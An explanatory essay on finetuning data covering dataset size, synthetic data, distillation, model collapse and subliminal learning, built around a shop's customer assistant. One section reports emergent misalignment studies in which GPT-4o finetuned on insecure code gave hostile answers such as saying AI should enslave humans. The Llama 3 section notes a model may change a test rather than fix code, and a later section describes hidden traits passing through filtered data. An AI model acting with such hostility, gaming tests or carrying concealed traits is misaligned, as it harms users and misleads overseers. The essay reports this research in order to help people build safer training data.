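Huyen recommends starting with 50 to 100 carefully made examples. If finetuning on them clearly improves the model, more examples will probably help, but if there is no improvement, more data will rarely fix the problem.

The team can then train on increasingly large subsets and plot the score against the number of examples. Each subset should be a random sample so that the mix of conversations stays the same. Suppose the assistant passes 60% of the shop's tests after 500 conversations, 70% after 1,000 and 79% after 2,000. Another 2,000 would probably be worth collecting. If the scores were 60%, 62% and 62%, more of the same would add little, though adding a kind of conversation missing from the set might still help.

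How much finetuning data a model needs depends partly on how hard the task is and how well the base model already does it. In OpenAI experiments described in the notes on Huyen's book, more advanced models did better after finetuning on 100 examples, but all the models performed similarly after 550,000. A team with little data is therefore better off starting from a more advanced model.

According to the notes, full finetuning needs orders of magnitude more data than methods like LoRA. But Thinking Machines Lab found that the two can learn at nearly the same pace, which is evidence against this claim.

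Very long pre-training can cause ossification, which makes a model's weights hard to change through finetuning. According to *Dataset Engineering*, the effect is strongest in small models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found something similar in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) when they tested OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. After instruction finetuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Because the best model before finetuning may not be the best after it, a team choosing between base models should finetune each on a small sample and compare the results.

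### Can a small dataset beat a large one?

In *Chapter Summaries*, Huyen writes that a little good data can do more for a model than a lot of noisy data. Three different claims can hide in that sentence:

- When two datasets are the same size, the better one produces the better model.
- A small, good dataset is enough to bring out abilities that a model already has.
- Once a team has a small, good dataset, more examples stop helping.

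All three draw on an experiment by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). In *LIMA*, they finetuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had only been pre-trained, on 1,000 examples. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote another 200. Crowd workers then compared the finetuned model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA finetuned on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, an AI-generated dataset. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time.

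Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that finetuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

They also tested quality and quantity separately on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each set, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Making the filtered set up to 16 times as large did not improve the grade. But the extra examples all came from Stack Exchange, so this is weak evidence about the effect of adding different kinds of examples.

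Another of their tests shows how much a few examples of a missing kind can help. The original 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA lost track of the conversation in 6 of 10 tests. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. A shop that trains a model only on single questions and answers might see the same weakness when customers ask follow-up questions.

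LIMA dealt with the style of a model's answers. Two projects in early 2025 tested whether a small dataset could also teach a model to work through hard problems. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the 24,496 that remained, they sampled across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning, and ended up with 1,000.

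They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on this set and on several alternatives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school students), MATH500 (a wider set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions).

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
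| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected as above | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Careful selection clearly helped when the dataset size stayed at 1,000. Training on the full set might have been much better or somewhat worse than training on the selected set. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the 95% interval for the full set's advantage ran from −13 to +20 points. Training on the full set also took 394 GPU hours, compared with 7 for the selected set.

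Ye, Huang and colleagues' *LIMO* (2025) used an even smaller final set of 817 problems. The team started with tens of millions, discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those that much stronger models also often failed. It then balanced the subjects and took care over the written solutions. The resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, while earlier models finetuned on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Because the examples differed in quality as well as number, this comparison cannot show that size is unimportant. Finding the small set also took a lot of compute, since strong models had to attempt a huge number of problems.

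Ye and colleagues argue that so few examples can suffice only when pre-training has already supplied the knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI*, from March 2026, similarly concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is latent in the pre-trained weights. This need not conflict with ossification, since a heavily trained model could be easy to steer towards something it already does and hard to change in other ways. In the shop's case, pre-training included many examples of a polite tone but not the current catalogue, which 1,000 examples of good replies would not supply either.

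The claim that more examples stop helping has held up least well. Even in the s1 comparison, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek finetuned on 800,000 examples from its R1 model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while s1 reached at most 56.7%, with software that made it reason for longer. Dataset size may not explain the whole gap, because R1 may have been a better source of examples than Gemini.

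In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) examined these choices in more than 1,000 experiments. They compared 62 sources of questions by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples from each. The best source of mathematics questions gave an average score of 58.8% on mathematics tests, while a weak one gave 38.6%. They had to repeat questions from small sources to reach 31,600 examples, which may explain some of the difference. Their successive models all had 7 billion parameters, while both the data and the recipe grew.

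| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |

The last step added only a fifth more examples, so most of that gain probably came from better questions and a better teacher, the model that wrote the answers. But Guha and colleagues also found that enlarging the dataset by having the teacher answer each question up to 16 times brought significant gains, which suggests that repeated questions are useful if the answers show different ways to reason. Their final dataset also beat the small s1 and LIMO-style sets when they trained the same Qwen model on each. Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA later reported in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) that adding questions and adding answers per question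 both improved reasoning, and that adding questions helped more.

Some of the OpenThoughts results complicate Huyen's advice on quality and coverage. Questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture of 8 or 16, so the added variety did not make up for the weaker questions. Removing wrong answers brought no significant improvement. The s1 dataset is consistent with this, as only 53.6% of its solutions were correct. A failed attempt at a hard problem may still contain useful reasoning. The shop should still remove wrong replies, because a customer who asks about returns needs the right answer.

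For tone, about 1,000 good conversations would be a sensible first target. Questions like the one about the charger may need many more. Finetuning on increasingly large subsets of the data and plotting the model's performance would show whether they do.

### When a dataset teaches more than intended

A small dataset can also change behaviour that its makers never thought about. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the finetuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on those questions.

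The code alone did not cause this. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the same flawed code left the model's other behaviour almost unchanged. With the original requests, the model may have learned something like a willingness to harm the user, which then affected its other answers. The number of different examples also mattered. Training repeatedly on 500 of them had a much weaker effect than training once on all 6,000.

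In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it in a model with 14 billion parameters, so an adapter's small capacity offers little protection.

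The main follow-up on the cause came from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that changed when GPT-4o learned from bad examples. One pattern that became more active was associated with morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the finetuned model reduced them. Further finetuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

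These datasets were far worse than a typical shop's records. But if some of the shop's top salespeople had hidden product faults from customers, their conversations could still teach the model the wrong lesson, even if they were friendly, fluent and correctly formatted. A test with only questions about orders and returns might not reveal this, so the shop should also ask the finetuned model questions unrelated to its work.

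## Training data written by AI

In Huyen's example of building a dataset, a model wrote 2,000 of the instructions and people wrote the responses. The shop could have a model write both. It has few conversations with angry customers, and its staff would need weeks to write a thousand good replies, which a model could draft in an afternoon.

Synthetic data is training data that a program or an AI model generates. The reader's notes in *Dataset Engineering* give Huyen's five reasons for using it:

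- It increases the quantity of data.
- It widens coverage. The shop can ask for 50 complaints about engraved gifts even if it has only ever received two.
- It can improve quality. The notes cite a 2022 Anthropic paper in which generated datasets matched or beat human-written ones on some tasks. Some teams also prefer AI for judging which of two responses is better, because people get tired and inconsistent.
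- It protects privacy, since invented customers have no real addresses to leak.
- It makes distillation possible, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher.

Synthetic data is more common in post-training than in pre-training. According to the notes, AI can reshape existing knowledge but struggles to produce new knowledge. If the shop asks a model for conversations about a new kettle without supplying the kettle's specification, the model will have to make up the details.

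Huyen says a team must evaluate generated data before training on it. She writes in *Chapter Summaries* that verifying data is even harder to automate than generating it, and that people are more likely to use generated data they can evaluate reliably. This favours code and mathematics, because a computer can run a program to see whether it works, or compare an answer with the known one. No such test can show whether a reply would calm an angry customer.

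### The Llama 3 coding pipeline

Huyen's main example is the method Meta used to generate over 2.7 million coding examples for the supervised finetuning of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Generate problems. Meta's team showed the model random snippets of real code and asked for programming problems inspired by them, which led it to less common topics. Suppose a snippet calculates library fines, and the model turns it into a task about whether an order is still within a 14-day return period.
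2. Write solutions. The model solves the problem in a given programming language and explains its thinking in comments.
3. Test them. Ordinary software looks for syntax errors and other faults. The model also writes unit tests, which run the solution on particular cases. One might check that the shop accepts a return on day 14.
4. Correct errors. If the solution rejects the return on day 14, the model receives the problem, the faulty code and the error message, and tries again. Only examples that pass every check enter the dataset.
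5. Translate between languages. The model rewrites code from common languages such as Python in less common ones such as PHP. Software then checks that the new version compiles and runs.
6. Check explanations by back-translation. A computer cannot run an explanation, so the model explains an existing piece of code and then rebuilds the code from the explanation alone. The model then grades how closely the result matches the original. If the explanation left out the 14-day limit, the rebuilt code would probably lack it too.

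The first four steps produced about a million dialogues, and back-translation about 1.2 million. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them. Meta repeated the process over several rounds, using each improved model to generate data for the next.

The Llama 3 results support Huyen's condition. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when trained on data from a larger model. But training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own unchecked output did not help and could make it worse. Running the code provided evidence of errors that the model could not get from its own answers.

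Passing the tests does not prove that a solution is correct. The same model writes the solution and the tests, so it may misread the problem the same way in both. When a test fails, the model may also change the test instead of the code.

Strict checks can also reduce coverage. Some of Meta's other coding examples mixed prose with fragments of code that could not run, so earlier versions of Llama 3 graded them for correctness and style. When the team kept only the examples with perfect marks, benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed too many of the hardest problems. The team fixed this by revising the responses to hard problems until the responses passed. A similar loss of hard problems may explain why Guha and colleagues found no significant improvement from removing wrong answers.

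### Checking mathematics, facts and tone

For mathematics, Llama 3 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that reached the correct answer. A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so the team also trained models to grade the individual steps.

Documents can be used to check facts in generated text. In one procedure, Llama 3 generated a question about a passage from its pre-training data, answered it several times, and graded the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it generated a refusal, which became a training example for declining questions the model can't answer correctly. The shop could similarly check generated replies about returns against its written policy.

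Tone is harder to check. Meta's early data had too many emojis and exclamation marks, and it overused phrases such as "I'm sorry". The team wrote rules to find these and reduce their share. It also scored general quality with a model trained on people's preferences and by asking Llama 3 for a rating, and the two scores often disagreed. If the shop generated a thousand replies to complaints, nearly all of them might open with the same apology. Each reply could pass a check on its own, so someone would have to read many of them together to notice.

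### Distillation and imitation

Huyen wrote about distillation in April 2023, a month after a Stanford group released Alpaca. The group had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, respond to 52,000 instructions, then finetuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on the responses. Generating the data cost under $500, and training cost under $100. At ten minutes per response, people would have needed more than 8,600 hours to write the same number. Huyen wrote that the finetuned model behaved similarly to text-davinci-003. *Dataset Engineering* adds a commercial case from her book, in which BuzzFeed used LoRA and examples from text-davinci-003 to finetune Flan-T5, a smaller model, and cut the cost of running its model by 80%.

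In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published in May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined how similar such students really are to their teachers. They finetuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did 81% of the time. Almost all of that student's answers sounded authoritative. But the students did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse. Asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, one student gave a well-organized answer that was completely wrong.

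Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower kind of imitation. They finetuned LLaMA on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that they had ChatGPT write in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. The table shows the students' scores on that test, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Finetuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
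| Generated questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow data closed much of the gap. Part of the gain may have come from the format of the answers, because the test counted only exact matches and the models learned from the narrow data to answer in a few words.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the general gap would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or better base models. Later projects that distilled reasoning models had both more data and better base models. Guha and colleagues' best student and the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output each learned from around a million examples and solved about 70% of AIME 2024. Style cannot explain these scores, since only the final answer counts on AIME. The examples also contained long worked solutions, which gave the students far more of the teacher's method than a finished chat reply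 does.

For the shop, imitation should work well for tone, but questions like the one about the charger would need many worked solutions from the teacher.

### Model collapse

Alpaca's data passed from one model to another only once. If each new model trains on the output of the last, small errors can build up. In this process, called model collapse, rare cases disappear first and then quality falls.

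A bell curve shows how this happens. Draw 100 random samples from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, then fit a new distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Their own mean lies slightly closer to them than the true mean does, so this figure is on average 1% too small. Now discard the samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, and fit again. For n samples a round, the expected variance after k rounds is

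(1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, it is 0.99 after one round and about 0.37 after 100 rounds. By then, values far from the centre, which were rare to begin with, have almost vanished.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) corrected the 1% bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still tended to zero in every run. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the original. The average across runs stays at 1 because the variance temporarily grows very large in a few of them.

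The same thing happens to rare words and topics. Suppose 1 of the shop's 10,000 conversations concerns an engraved watch, and a model reproduces the frequencies exactly. If the shop generates 10,000 new conversations, there is a 37% chance that none will mention an engraved watch, in which case the next model won't be trained on the topic. If there had been ten such conversations, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original data, so collapse could be slow with large datasets. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that real models' output tends to leave out rare content, so they may forget faster.

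Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each model only on the previous model's output, and the rare cases in the original data disappeared over several rounds.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real data and added each round's synthetic data to it, and collapse no longer occurred. The bell curve shows why. If every round adds 100 samples to the pool, the new samples make up a shrinking share of it, so the expected loss of variance in round k is 1/(100k²) instead of 1/100. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total expected loss stays within about 1.64%.

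| Round | Expected variance, old samples discarded | Expected variance, all samples kept | Real share of kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% | 1% |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), whose title refers to the same constant, studies this approach and likewise concludes that a team can avoid collapse by using all the real and synthetic data accumulated so far.

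Researchers still disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. But its experiments held the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaced a real one. The two sides also measure different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a survey that found eight definitions of model collapse. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with real data counts, so even the 1.64% loss would qualify. Under others, the error has to keep growing or rare cases have to disappear.

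Researchers also disagree about whether real data must keep a minimum share of the training data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one analysis that requires a non-negligible share. *Position* (2025) argues that this condition is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary, because when data accumulates, the error stays bounded even as the real share tends to zero. The bell curve example is consistent with this, though a bell curve is a far simpler model than one that writes customer conversations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also suggests choosing which generated examples to keep. In its tests on image models, a selection method based on entropy, a measure of variety, reduced collapse.

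Most of this theory concerns output that nobody has checked, unlike Meta's code, which was checked. According to *Dataset Engineering*, Huyen's book says that careful use of synthetic data can avoid collapse, and the later work is mostly consistent with this. A single round of generated complaints poses little risk to the shop. The risk would be greater if the shop retrained the assistant every year on the assistant's own conversations and deleted the ones its staff had written. The shop should keep the staff-written conversations and add new human ones when it can.

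### Traits that filters miss

In July 2025, after Huyen's book had appeared, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a problem they called subliminal learning, which checking examples might not solve. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model was told to love cats and then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded any output containing anything but numbers and separators, and finetuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely to choose cats.

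The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent in open ones. Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models that had started pre-training from different random weights. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's output on any subject also moves its weights towards the teacher's, and those weights also affect its answers about animals.

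Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. A Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 LoRA adapter, but only to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those used in training. They saw no effect with full finetuning and concluded that LoRA was responsible.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced the effect with full finetuning, so LoRA is not necessary. They also found it between different models, though it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the median increase among those students. The first three rows are for Pythia, a family of small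 models that have only been pretrained.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text, so ordinary distillation might transfer less.

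To find what carried the preference, they then replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, so the order of the numbers and their relation to the prompt could no longer matter. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. A reviewer reading one list at a time would find nothing to object to, because the signal lies in how often each number appears across the whole dataset.

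Filtering is useful for removing bugs, wrong answers and customers' addresses, but it cannot guarantee that the data carries none of the teacher's traits. Suppose the shop tells a teacher to promote extended warranties in example conversations, then changes its mind and deletes every conversation that mentions one. A student built on the same base model might still pick up some of the habit. Regenerating the conversations without the instruction would be safer. Using a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk, but Tang, Anand and Paulo's results show that it may not eliminate it. Their experiments covered only preferences for animals, trees and colours in mostly small models, so they are limited evidence of how strongly a sales habit would transfer.

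Jürß and Liò (2026) found in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that comparing a dataset as a whole with unbiased models' answers to the same prompts can reveal the topic of a hidden bias, though less reliably when nobody knows which model wrote the data.

### Data origins and licences

The shop should therefore record which model wrote each example, and with what prompt. Tracing this is harder for a dataset from the internet, which may mix human and generated text without labels. The teacher's training data is often secret. Gudibande and colleagues warned that ChatGPT might have trained on some of their test questions, which would have inflated its scores.

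They also raised the unsettled question of how companies might use the law to stop others from imitating their models. Before training, the shop should check the licence of any dataset it downloads and the teacher model's terms of use, since either may restrict what it can do with the finetuned model.
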